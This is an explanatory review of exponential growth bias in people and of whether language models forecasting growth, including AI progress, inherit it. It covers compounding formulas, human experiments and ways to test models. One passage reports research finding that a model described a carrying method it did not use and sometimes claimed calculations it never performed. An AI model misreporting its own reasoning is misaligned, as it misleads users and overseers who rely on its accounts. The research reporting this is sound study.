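# Whether Language Models Inherit the Human Tendency to Underestimate Exponential Growth

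## Exponential growth, the human error about it, and how a language model forecasts

Exponential growth bias is the systematic tendency to judge exponential growth as slower and closer to linear than it is. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with questions about savings, pollution and epidemics, and people's answers are usually too low. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, and many users now ask them for forecasts. A simple argument is that models will underestimate growth, including the growth of AI's own abilities, because they learn from people who underestimate it. Any step of this argument could fail. Testing it requires a little mathematics, a rough idea of how a model produces a number, and a distinction between the quite different tasks that researchers call "forecasting".

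### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per period. That percentage is its growth rate. A savings account that pays 10% a year on everything in it, earlier interest included, multiplies its balance by 1.1 every year: $1,000 becomes $1,100 after one year, $1,210 after two and about $17,400 after thirty. In general, a starting value x₀ that grows at rate i reaches

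x(t) = x₀ · (1+i)^t

after t periods, and (1+i)^t is the growth factor. Linear growth adds a constant amount instead. An account that paid its 10% on the original deposit only (simple interest) would add $100 every year and hold $4,000 after thirty.

A quantity that grows exponentially takes the same time to double each time. At a growth rate of i per year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1+i) years, or 7.3 years at 10%. For small rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means "fast". A town that grows by 1% a year grows exponentially and doubles in about 70 years.

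A logarithmic scale spaces values by their ratio, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives ln x(t) = ln x₀ + t · ln(1+i), which is a straight line with slope ln(1+i). Exponential growth therefore looks straight on a logarithmic chart, and a forecast that underestimates it appears as a line that is too flat.

Few real quantities grow exponentially forever. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, or a government intervenes; a housing boom ends in a crash. A break after which a series no longer follows its earlier trend is called a regime change. Anyone who forecasts a growing quantity must therefore judge both where a constant growth rate would lead and whether the rate will stay constant. Exponential growth bias is an error in the first judgment.

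### Two formulas for the error

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, defined exponential growth bias as the "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them ...". Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, described it as a partial neglect of compounding, the process by which earlier growth itself grows. Both papers give a formula in which a single number measures the size of the error.

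Königsheim, Lukas and Nöth (2017), in *Individual Preferences and the Exponential Growth Bias*, write out Stango and Zinman's version. A biased person perceives the growth factor as

(1+i)^((1−θ)t)

where theta (θ) is the share of compounding that the person neglects on a logarithmic scale. At θ = 0 the perception is correct. At θ = 0.2, which Königsheim and colleagues report as Stango and Zinman's median estimate, thirty years of growth feel like twenty-four. At 10% a year the perceived factor is then 1.1^24, about 9.8, where the true one is 17.4. On a logarithmic chart the person has drawn a straight line with 80% of the right slope. A negative θ means a line that is too steep, an overshoot. The idea is older than 2009: as Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out, the formula is a special case of a two-parameter model that the psychologists Wagenaar and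 Sagaria proposed in 1975.

Levy and Tasoff's formula starts from simple interest. Their parameter α measures accuracy, and the perceived factor at a constant rate is

(1+αi)^t + (1−α)·i·t

With α = 1 this is correct compounding. With α = 0 it is 1 + it, the straight line of simple interest. In between, the person reckons as if a share α of the interest stayed in the account and compounded while the rest went under the mattress. Half accuracy does not put the answer halfway. At 10% for thirty years and α = 0.5, the compounding part grows at only 5% and reaches 4.3, the mattress holds another 1.5, and the total is 5.8. (Schonger and Sele describe the model as a plain weighted average of the exponential and the linear result, which would give 10.7; the formula that Levy and Tasoff themselves state does not.)

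Theta has one great practical advantage. It can describe any forecast of a growing quantity, whoever or whatever produced it, because rearranging the first formula gives

θ = 1 − ln(forecast growth factor) / ln(true growth factor)

Someone who expects the account to grow fourfold has θ = 1 − ln 4 / ln 17.4, or 0.52, and someone who expects 25-fold growth has θ = −0.13.

| Perception of 10% a year for 30 years | Calculation | Growth factor | θ |
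|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1^30 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Stango and Zinman, θ = 0.2 | 1.1^24 | 9.8 | 0.20 |
| Levy and Tasoff, α = 0.5 | 1.05^30 + 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.38 |
| Simple interest, α = 0 | 1 + 3 | 4.0 | 0.52 |

Levy and Tasoff's formula probably describes how people think better than the θ formula does. With θ = 0.2, a person would misjudge even the first year, seeing growth of 7.9% instead of 10%, although nothing has had time to compound. Three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's sample got such one-period questions exactly right. The formulas also give different predictions for decline. An asset that loses 10% a year keeps 59% of its value after five years. Under Levy and Tasoff's formula, a person who ignores compounding subtracts 10 points five times and gets 50%, which is too low, while θ = 0.2 gives 66%, which is too high. Levy and Tasoff found that people underestimate the remaining value.

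Still, α is awkward for measuring other forecasters because its value depends on the length of the period. For the same account, ignoring compounding gives a growth factor of 4.0 with yearly periods and 3.9 with monthly ones. Theta does not change with the length of the period, and it works just as well for a problem that states a doubling time and no percentage. But two values of θ are comparable only if the true growth in the two problems was similar. A person who always ignores compounding has a θ of 0 after one year, 0.27 after ten and 0.52 after thirty.

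### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model is a program that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, it picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can give different numbers on different runs. Developers train the model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its internal parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and, in recent models, works through problems in writing before it answers.

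*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes what happened inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it added 36 and 59 and answered at once. Two computations ran in parallel, one producing a rough estimate of the sum and the other determining its last digit exactly. Nobody programmed this method; the model developed it through training on text. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's statement that it "compounded the interest" is therefore weak evidence that it did.

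Calculating thirty years of compound interest is harder than adding 36 and 59. A model that answers immediately can't write down intermediate results, so its answer may rest on a memorised example or a rough sense of size. If it writes out its reasoning, it can note that 1.1^10 is about 2.594 and cube that to get 17.4. Anthropic reports that such extended reasoning often gives better answers, but that the written steps are sometimes fabricated. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it inside the model.

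A third way is for the model to do the arithmetic with a calculator or a line of code, if it has access to those tools. Any remaining mistake then comes from how the model set up the problem. It may have used the wrong rate or the wrong number of periods, or assumed without good reason that the growth would last.

These differences matter because Stango and Zinman define the bias in terms of intuitive judgment. The nearest thing to intuition in a model is its immediate answer, and models in everyday use rely on that less and less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers had widely adopted the use of extra computing at the time of answering, and that AI agents had become better at using tools. Researchers, however, often limit reasoning to keep their tests cheap and uniform. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, set it to "minimal"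 in most of their experiments. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used the lowest setting each model supported, or a budget of 1,024 tokens. Such results describe a model answering with little reasoning, and may not hold for the same model with time to reason and a calculator.

### Three kinds of forecasting task

The simplest task is a stated-rate problem, where the forecaster gets the growth rate or the doubling time and has to work out a later or earlier value. In a typical one from Schonger and Sele, 974 people in a country have an infection, the number grows by 9% a day, and the forecaster has to estimate how many will have it in 30 days. The correct answer is 12,923. Their second version gives a doubling time of 8 days instead, which is nearly the same growth and leads to 13,105. Problems like these have one correct answer that anyone can compute, so θ measures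 the error cleanly.

In series continuation, the forecaster sees past values and has to supply future ones without being given the rule that generates them. In one experiment, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard model that moves people from susceptible to infected to recovered. They showed language models 60 steps of the rising phase as bare numbers, with no hint that these were infections, and asked for values up to 210 steps ahead. In the unseen part, a public-health intervention made cases peak and fall, at a time that could not be calculated from the values shown.

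"Too low" is ambiguous when a series stops following its trend. Suppose a series has grown by 10% per step, so its trend implies growth by a factor of 17.4 over the next thirty steps, but the growth breaks off and the series ends at 5 times its starting value. A forecast of 10 times the starting value is below the trend (θ = 0.19) but far above the outcome (θ = −0.43). The forecaster underestimated the compounding, as people tend to, and still overshot the outcome. If the series ends at or below its starting value, θ measured against the outcome has no sensible meaning, because the logarithm in the denominator is zero or negative. Studies of series with a regime change mostly compare forecasts with outcomes, so a forecaster can overshoot in them by extrapolating the growth correctly and missing the break.

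People mostly want forecasters to make judgmental forecasts of real events, such as how many people will catch measles this winter or what AI systems will be able to do in two years. Past data help, as does knowledge of the causes, the news and the plans of the people involved. A forecast that turns out too low might reflect a failure to compound, a belief that growth would slow, out-of-date information or ordinary caution, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone.

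Such forecasts are also slow and difficult to grade. Lee and colleagues note that a question about the future takes weeks or months to resolve, while the answer to a question about the past may already be stored in the model's parameters. Each real event also happens only once, which makes it hard to tell a bad forecast from bad luck. To avoid these problems, they use computer simulations, including a strategy game and a disease model. They pause a simulation, have a language model forecast from a written description of it, and then continue the simulation from that point 1,000 times with different random events. The 1,000 outcomes show what a good forecast would have been. However, accuracy in a strategy game may not indicate accuracy on real events, and the method can't help explain errors whose causes exist only outside the simulation.

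### Forecasts given as quantiles

A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so many studies ask for a quantile forecast, which gives several values, each with a stated probability that the outcome will fall below it. Merrill and colleagues ask for five values (p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90). For a town with 1,000 infections today, a forecast for next month might be 800, 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. The forecaster thinks the number is equally likely to end up above or below 3,000, and gives it a 10% chance of passing 12,000.

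One can check such statements against outcomes over many questions. In Lee and colleagues' test, outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's p75 value at most 25% of the time. If outcomes exceed it half the time, the upper values are too low, as one would expect from a forecaster who underestimates growth. If outcomes almost never exceed it, the upper values are too high.

The usual score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. For p90, the loss is 0.9 for every unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for every unit it is below. If 22,000 people in the town fall ill, the p90 of 12,000 has a loss of 9,000; if only 2,000 do, the loss is 1,000. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines such losses across the whole range of outcomes, and lower is better.

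A yes-or-no question tests much less of a forecast. This forecaster gives a 25% chance that infections will pass 6,000. The Brier score squares the difference between that probability and the result, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so if infections stay below 6,000 the score is 0.0625. It would be the same if the p90 had been 120,000 instead of 12,000, whereas with 2,000 infections the pinball loss on that p90 would have risen from 1,000 to 11,800. When a quantity is growing, the upper values of a forecast can be off by factors of ten, so the choice of score can decide which of two forecasters looks better.

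CRPS also penalizes an overshoot more than an undershoot by the same factor, because it measures error in units such as people or dollars rather than in ratios. If the outcome is 3,000, a p50 of 9,000 adds 3,000 points to the penalty and a p50 of 1,000 adds 1,000, although both are wrong by a factor of three. A poor score on a growing series does not show whether the forecast was too high or too low, so one has to check the forecast values.

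## How far people underestimate exponential growth

Most participants in experiments on exponential growth underestimate it, by an amount that depends heavily on the question. The typical participant neglects more than half of the compounding in some experiments, about a fifth in others, and none in a few versions. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, set out to review the studies on epidemics and had found about a dozen by February 2022. They ruled out averaging the results statistically because the studies' methods and measures of error differed too much.

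The studies also differ in what they count as an error. Some use problems that state the growth rate. Others ask participants to continue a series and treat any forecast below the later values as biased, although a participant may have had good reasons to expect the growth to slow.

### Number series and a pond of duckweed

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first well-known experiment in 1975, described in Teichman and Zamir's *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022). Participants saw an index of air pollution for the years 1970 to 1974, either as a curve or as the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some predicted the index for 1979 by intuition, and others estimated when it would reach 25,000 if nobody intervened. The experimenters counted 25,000 and 1979 as the correct answers. In some versions of the task, 90% of participants gave less than half of the correct value, and two-thirds gave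 less than a tenth. An answer of a tenth corresponds to a θ of about 0.45, so two-thirds of these participants neglected at least that share of the compounding. It made no difference whether they saw numbers or a curve, or whether they forecast every year up to 1979 or only the last.

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) summarised the 1975 results. People correctly continued a series with a constant growth factor, but the factor was far too small. Their exponent was typically less than a fifth of the true one, which means a θ above 0.8. The new experiment tested whether more data would improve forecasts and found that it made them worse. According to Teichman and Zamir, people forecast better from the series 3, 20, 148 than from 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148, although both cover the same period and the same growth.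 Each step looks more dramatic when there are fewer points.

In a 1979 study, the same two psychologists presented exponential growth without numbers. Participants watched a 10 by 10 centimetre square on a screen, which represented a pond, fill at an exponential rate with small squares representing duckweed. They had to predict when the pond would be full. They overestimated how long this would take, so the error is not just a difficulty with large numerals.

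Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors with decreasing functions than with growing ones, whether they saw numbers or graphs. When the decreasing functions were shown as numbers, about a quarter of the participants answered correctly.

Teichman and Zamir report that Hanjo Hamann pointed out in 2022 that the number series in the 1975 experiment was not really exponential and that air pollution need not grow exponentially either. The departure from an exponential series is too small to explain the result. Each of the five numbers is between 2.3 and 2.9 times the one before, and multiplying by about 2.7 each year gives roughly 22,000 for 1979 instead of 25,000. That difference hardly matters when most people answered below 2,500. The objection about pollution is more serious, because a participant who expected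 factories to close or governments to act had a reason to answer low, at least in the version that did not rule this out.

### Savings and loans

Economists took up the question because compound interest affects how much people save and borrow. Stango and Zinman used the 1977 and 1983 rounds of the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which American households estimated the interest rate on a debt repaid monthly over one year. As Levy and Tasoff recount, 98% guessed too low. Households with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, held less of their wealth in stocks and had a lower net worth.

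The 98% figure probably overstates how many people misjudge compounding. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays it in 12 monthly instalments of $100. Dividing the extra $200 by the loan gives 20%, but the true rate is about 35% a year, because the borrower pays the debt down every month and on average owes little more than half of it. Compounding the monthly rate over the year adds only another six points. Forgetting about the repayments could alone make a respondent's answer far too low.

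Levy and Tasoff asked about growth directly in an online experiment, which 569 members of a representative panel of American households completed. In one question, participants had to name the fixed sum that would equal the value of a $100 asset after it grew by 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, while simple interest gives $300. Participants earned 80 cents for an answer within 10% of the correct one, less for a larger error, and nothing if they were off by more than half. They had a week to respond and could have used a calculator or asked a friend.

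Even so, 33% of them had an α of exactly zero, so they answered as if interest never earned interest. Only 4% were fully correct. The median α was 0.53, which implies an answer of about $375 to the question above and a θ of 0.31. People were fairly consistent, since 62% of the control-group participants with an α of zero on the first ten questions had an α of zero again on a second set. Participants without the bias had 55% to 90% more savings and investments than fully biased ones with similar incomes, ages and education, though Levy and Tasoff warn that this correlation does not show what caused what.

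This is the best single estimate of how common the error is. The sample was representative, each question had one right answer, and participants had a financial incentive and tools to answer correctly. However, some people who could have calculated the answer may not have bothered for 80 cents.

### The COVID-19 experiments

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when confirmed coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days, from 17 to 21 March. On average they underestimated the growth over this period by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two,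 rising in an almost straight line that was much too flat. Conservatives' guesses rose more slowly than liberals' and were higher for the early days.

The early guesses were too high, so a belief that the epidemic was small can't explain the result. It is less clear that people misjudged exponential growth. The task was about recent news and required no forecasting. Someone who knew the counts only vaguely, and gave a similar guess for every day, would also produce guesses that rise too slowly. The political difference is another reason for doubt, since there is no obvious reason why conservatives should be worse at compounding.

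Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, asked 334 participants from 43 countries to forecast case counts. Participants saw real counts for three consecutive weeks and predicted the next two, with a small bonus for predictions within 5% of the true number. The counts came from Germany, the United States, France and Spain, with the countries' names removed. The paper's measure of bias is the same as θ, and its median was 0.42 for one week ahead and 0.46 for two.

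The forecasts accelerated, but not enough. In the later phase of the outbreaks, cases rose on average to about 17,000 and then to 56,000, while the median forecasts were 9,500 and 18,000. The typical participant expected the second week to add 1.6 times as many cases as the first, but the actual ratio was 2.9. Living through an outbreak did not improve forecasts, and the median θ was 0.22 higher in countries that already had 1,000 cases or more than in countries with fewer than 100. Banerjee and colleagues call this finding perplexing and suggest that hope or optimism might play a part.

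The experimenters picked the four countries because they had major outbreaks by 21 March 2020, which probably makes the bias look larger than it was. Participants saw three numbers without the country's name, so they could not know that the outbreak had become a major one. A forecaster who allowed for the chance that a country would contain the virus might have been right on average across all countries and still have appeared biased on these four.

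### What makes the error larger or smaller

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) gave some students growth rates and others doubling times that described almost the same growth. The 459 participants were students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, who agreed not to use calculators. In one problem, already described above, 974 infections grow for 30 days by 9% a day or double every 8 days. In a faster version, infections grow by 26% a day or double every 3 days. The country could achieve the slower growth with measures such as social distancing.

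The table shows the median answers converted to θ, along with the θ of Levy and Tasoff's median participant for comparison. The last column gives the θ of a person who ignores compounding completely.

| Stated growth | True growth factor | θ of the median answer | θ if compounding is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% per period, 20 periods (Levy and Tasoff) | 6.7 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 9% a day, 30 days (Schonger and Sele) | 13.3 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
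| Doubling every 8 days, 30 days (Schonger and Sele) | 13.5 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| 26% a day, 30 days (Schonger and Sele) | 1,026 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Doubling every 3 days, 30 days (Schonger and Sele) | 1,024 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Faster growth made the error larger. At 26% a day, the median answer was 15,000 infections, when the correct number was about a million. At 9%, it was 5,000, when the correct number was about 13,000. Much of the rise in θ follows arithmetically from the faster growth, as the last column shows, and in both problems the median student's answer was only a little above a linear projection. Teichman and Zamir cite a 1992 investment study by Benzion and colleagues in which the bias increased with both the interest rate and the duration. When rates are low and horizons short, even a severe bias has little effect. Someone who ignores compounding underestimates the total by 25% after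 20 periods at 5%, and by 55% at 10%.

Stating a doubling time instead of a growth rate improved answers more than any other change that kept the question the same. The median answer to the faster problem rose from 15,000 to 256,000. The median for the slower one rose to 15,000, slightly above the correct value, and only 41% of the students gave answers that were too low. So on some problems, a typical person without a calculator shows no exponential growth bias.

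Schonger and Sele also reversed the question, asking other students how long it would take for a million people to be infected. Without the measures, the correct answer was 30 days, and so was the median answer, whether students had read a growth rate or a doubling time. Only 21% of those who had read a doubling time overestimated the time, whereas 90% of students given a growth rate of 26% a day had underestimated the number of infections in the usual question. Asking for a smaller number does not explain the improvement, because a person with a θ of 0.61 should expect the millionth case after about 76 days. The duckweed study also asked for a time and did find a bias, but its participants had to judge the speed of growth by eye.

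People's estimates of a policy's benefit depend on how the question is asked. Slowing daily growth from 26% to 9% would have prevented about 986,000 infections within 30 days, but the median student estimated 8,600. Students who were asked how much time the measures would gain answered 60 days, somewhat more than the correct 50.

The evidence on graphs is mixed. Banerjee and colleagues gave some participants a graph and others the plain numbers, and those with numbers made smaller errors. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found no difference. Levy and Tasoff showed some participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate. The graph had no effect, even though participants could have read several of the answers off it.

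The disagreement may be partly due to whether the vertical axis is linear or logarithmic. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The error was largest with a linear axis that ran up to 10,000, which made the early growth look almost flat, as a small outbreak does in a newspaper chart next to a bigger one. With a logarithmic axis, the axis's range made no difference, and forecasts were close to correct for the slowest of the five epidemics, which grew by 31% a day on average. People underestimated faster growth with either kind of axis.

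A logarithmic axis can help people compare growth, but it can also lead them to misread values and overestimate exponential growth. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested 95 students in Vilnius with invented case numbers for three countries. With a logarithmic axis, 96% correctly identified which of two countries a third would come to resemble, compared with 60% with a linear axis. But when they had to read a value off the chart, only 42% were correct with the logarithmic axis, compared with 86% with the linear one. Many took the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis to mean 500, when it means about 300. The students' forecasts were too low with a linear axis and too high with a logarithmic one.

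### Warnings, tools and education

Knowing about the bias does not remove it. Schonger and Sele asked their students how they thought other participants had answered. Among those who estimated case numbers for the faster epidemic, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group believed that others had answered too low, though most of these students had done so themselves. The question was only about other people, so students could know of the bias and still assume that it did not affect their own answers.

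Other experiments suggest that people do make this assumption. In Levy and Tasoff's laboratory experiment, described in a 2012 draft of their paper, participants lost an average of $13.94 to mistakes but were willing to pay only $5.76 for the correct answer. They apparently believed that they would earn 74% more than they did. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports that people also overestimate how well they could solve such problems with a spreadsheet.

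A warning can work better when it comes with information. In their second experiment, Lammers and colleagues told half of the participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that American cases were doubling every three days. These participants' guesses then curved upward more sharply, and they supported social distancing more strongly. It is hard to say whether the warning or the doubling time helped, since the message contained both.

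Financial rewards have done little to improve people's estimates of exponential growth. Teichman and Zamir describe a study by Christandl and Fetchenhauer in which prizes for accuracy made people spend longer on their estimates without improving them. Goda and colleagues raised the maximum reward from $15 to $75 and also found no effect on accuracy.

More surprisingly, McKenzie and Liersch found no difference between participants told to use a calculator or pencil and paper and those forbidden to. A conceptual error may explain this. Cordes, Foltice and Langer argue in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that a calculator solves arithmetic problems but doesn't correct a general misunderstanding of how exponential growth works. Someone who believes that 10% growth for 20 periods means 200% will get 200% from the calculator. In Levy and Tasoff's sample, the 6% who reported using an online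 calculator did much better, with a mean α of 0.84 against 0.52 for the rest, but they had chosen to use one and may have understood the problem better to begin with.

Mathematical education has a smaller effect than one might expect. Levy and Tasoff found no relation between α and education. Goda and colleagues, however, found that people with higher education and higher IQ were less biased, and Christandl and Fetchenhauer found that advanced students of economics and business were less biased than other students, but not free of the error. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues tested students in Vilnius, half of them in computer science and half in foreign languages. They found no significant difference between the two groups at first, although the computer scientists were more confident. Each group had only about two dozen students per type of axis, so the study could easily have missed a moderate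 difference at this stage. After everyone saw two slides explaining the chart, the language students' mean forecast on the linear axis rose from 282 to 406 and the computer scientists' from 414 to 615. The correct value was 640. The computer scientists' larger gain suggests that mathematical training helps mainly when something prompts people to apply it.

Practice with immediate feedback greatly improves short forecasts. In an experiment by Mackinnon and Wearing that Teichman and Zamir describe, people predicted the next value of the same series 100 times in a row, saw the correct value after each prediction, and became very accurate. When they had to predict two values before seeing the results, their errors were still small but about ten times as large. Experience outside the laboratory may also help. Israelis who had lived through very high inflation in the early 1980s estimated its growth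 better than Canadians did.

People also do better when they work through the growth step by step. In their third experiment, Lammers and colleagues told all participants the current number of infections and the doubling time of three days, and asked for the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the numbers for days 3, 6, 9 and 12, so that each step was a single doubling. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the day-15 number.

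Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment with 124 German students in November 2020 and got estimates 142% higher with the steps. They also noticed that many Americans in the original data had given unrealistically high numbers from the first step on, and they suspect that 10% to 15% of them had not read the questions properly or had answered at random. Careless answers push the average up because they can be much further above the correct answer than below it. Averages from such samples can therefore hide part of the underestimation, which is a reason to prefer medians.

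### When a low forecast is reasonable

In the German experiment, both groups read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March 2020 and about 50,000 three days later, and had to estimate the number on 9 April. If cases keep doubling every three days, the answer is 1.6 million. Only the group that worked in steps was told to keep doubling the number. The other group had to decide from two data points how the epidemic would continue. The country had fewer than half a million confirmed cases on 9 April, because the spread had slowed. A student who answered 500,000 would have been nearly right, but would have had a θ of 0.34 measured against continued doubling, about the same as the typical participant in Levy and Tasoff's study.

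In any task that shows past values and leaves the future open, including the pollution index and the weekly case counts, a person who has learned from experience that growth runs into limits will forecast less than the exponential curve, and an experimenter who assumes unbroken growth will record this as bias. The very large errors in these studies are still hard to explain as caution. After seeing pollution rise from 55 to 148 in a year, two-thirds of the participants expected less than 2,500 five years later. Some may have expected a slowdown, but nothing in the series pointed to one.

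Problems with a stated growth rate are a better test of whether people underestimate exponential growth. No vaccine or lockdown would slow an asset that "grows at an interest rate of 10% each period", yet a third of Levy and Tasoff's participants ignored compounding completely. The Swiss students' underestimates are also hard to explain by doubt that an epidemic could grow by 26% a day for a month. Students with that doubt should also have expected the millionth infection to come late or never, but the median student asked for a date got it exactly right.

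The strongest evidence that compounding is the problem comes from questions where neglecting it makes the answer too high. If an asset gains 25% and then loses 20%, it is back where it started, but someone who adds the percentages expects a 5% gain. Levy and Tasoff asked a question of this kind, with alternating rates that cancelled out exactly. In their study, 58% of participants thought the asset would gain value, 22% thought it would lose value and 20% answered correctly. They also report an experiment by Ensthaler and colleagues on an asset that had an equal chance of gaining 70% or losing 60% in each period. One gain and one loss together leave 68% of the original value, so the typical outcome after many periods is a heavy loss, but participants dramatically overestimated it. Cautiously expecting growth to slow would not explain either mistake.

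## What it would mean for a model to inherit the bias

Applied to AI's own progress, the argument that models underestimate growth because people do has five premises:

1. People underestimate exponential growth.
2. The text that people write contains this error.
3. A model trained on the text reproduces the error.
4. The error survives when the model reasons in writing or uses a calculator.
5. AI progress is exponential over the period of the forecast.

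The conclusion is that people who ask an AI assistant how fast AI will progress will get answers that are too low. If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

### What would defeat each premise

The human tendency to underestimate exponential growth is well established for problems that state a growth rate. The first premise would still fail for AI if people thought about AI in terms that remove the error. For instance, the typical student in Schonger and Sele's study did not underestimate an epidemic described as doubling every 8 days.

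What people write may also be more accurate than what they guess. The experiments recorded quick estimates that nobody would have published, whereas much of the text about compound interest probably comes from textbooks, banks and journalists who calculated their figures. If most of those figures are correct, the training text mostly lacks the error, at least in its numbers. Some published figures are wrong, though. A University of Kansas article, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times and becomes "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct amount is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

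Researchers disagree about how much of language models' bias comes from training on human text. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) describes a good language model as a probability distribution that closely approximates that of human language. A good model of text in which people underestimate exponential growth should then underestimate it too. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that copying explains little by itself, since models also seem to have biases of their own. Models would not inherit the bias if they learned from text containing both wrong guesses and correct calculations, and used the calculations whenever they answered questions.

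The argument fails if a model compounds correctly once it writes out the steps or runs code. Models probably do so when a problem states the growth rate. Correct compounding is less likely to settle a forecast of AI progress, which also requires judging the growth rate and how long the growth will last. Reasoning may not improve those judgments, and the resulting errors may not be underestimates. In the strategy game that Merrill and colleagues used, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts because their upper estimates were too high, and this pattern was stronger among models that used their default reasoning.

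AI progress could slow during the forecast period, in which case a forecast below the exponential trend would be correct. If progress sped up, even a perfect extrapolation of the earlier rate would be too low. A model can therefore underestimate AI progress without having inherited the bias. A model whose training text ended a year before the question may also understate what AI can do because it has no information about that year.

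### Three tests of inheritance

A model has inherited exponential growth bias if it underestimates exponential growth under the same conditions as people do, and does so because of what it learned from human text. The direction of the error, the conditions under which it occurs, and its cause each need a separate test.

The test of direction needs both questions where neglecting compounding makes answers too low and questions where it makes them too high. A model that simply tends to give small numbers would be too low on both. Levy and Tasoff asked people both kinds of question. Participants' answers were on (geometric) average 43% below the correct value where the bias predicts low answers, and 23% above it where the bias predicts high answers, although the median answer to the second kind was correct.

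To pass the test of conditions, a model's error should grow and shrink with the same changes to a question as the human error does. Testing faster growth shows little, because it raises θ for anyone who extrapolates in a straight line. Changes that leave the mathematics alone are more informative, such as stating a doubling time instead of a percentage, or asking for the intermediate steps. A model could also pass in part, by matching the pattern of human answers but not their numerical values. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, a 2026 study of how models interpret probability words, found that nearly all models ranked the words in the same order as people do. The models disagreed most about "possible", which people also interpret in two ways. But they assigned higher probabilities to the words than people do.

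Models and people can also produce similar results for different reasons. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models learned from experience which options to choose, and their overall choices looked human because they strongly tended to follow the most recent outcomes. However, the models behaved very differently from people after particular events.

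The test of origin is the hardest. *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?*, an informal post about an early ChatGPT model, distinguishes between biases that a model inherits from its data and biases that it discovers as useful shortcuts. A preference for straight lines could be such a shortcut. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), about 75% of the functions that a language model generated were linear and 12% were exponential, which according to the paper resembles the real-world mix. A model that expects a line because most relationships are linear has learned something true, but it will still be wrong about the exponential ones.

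Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, developed a way to trace biases to a stage of training. They post-trained two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data (example instructions and answers). They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, then measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The difference was modest. On a scale where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by pre-training scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the difference in their biases may not come from their pre-training text.

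The same experiments give a reason to doubt that training on human text always produces human errors. One of the biases tested was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both models had belief bias scores close to zero before post-training. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50, in the human direction, and OLMo scored −0.32, in the opposite direction.

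A low answer alone doesn't fully pass any of the three tests. Suppose a model's answer is that money growing at 10% a year will increase 12-fold in thirty years, which is a θ of 0.13. This one error is in the direction the bias predicts, but the next run might produce 20-fold growth, an overestimate. We also can't tell from the answer what would make the error larger or where it came from.

### Similar errors with other causes

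An arithmetic slip can look like the bias. The answer of 184 billion dollars in the penny example has a θ of 0.31, the same as the median participant in Levy and Tasoff's study. But its first three digits are correct, and nobody gets those by intuition, so someone must have done the calculation and then lost six zeros. Over many problems, slips should make answers too high as well as too low. Levy and Tasoff used a one-period question to check numeracy, and 4% of participants gave only the interest, $4 instead of $104. Mistakes on this question were unrelated to how biased a person was on the other questions.

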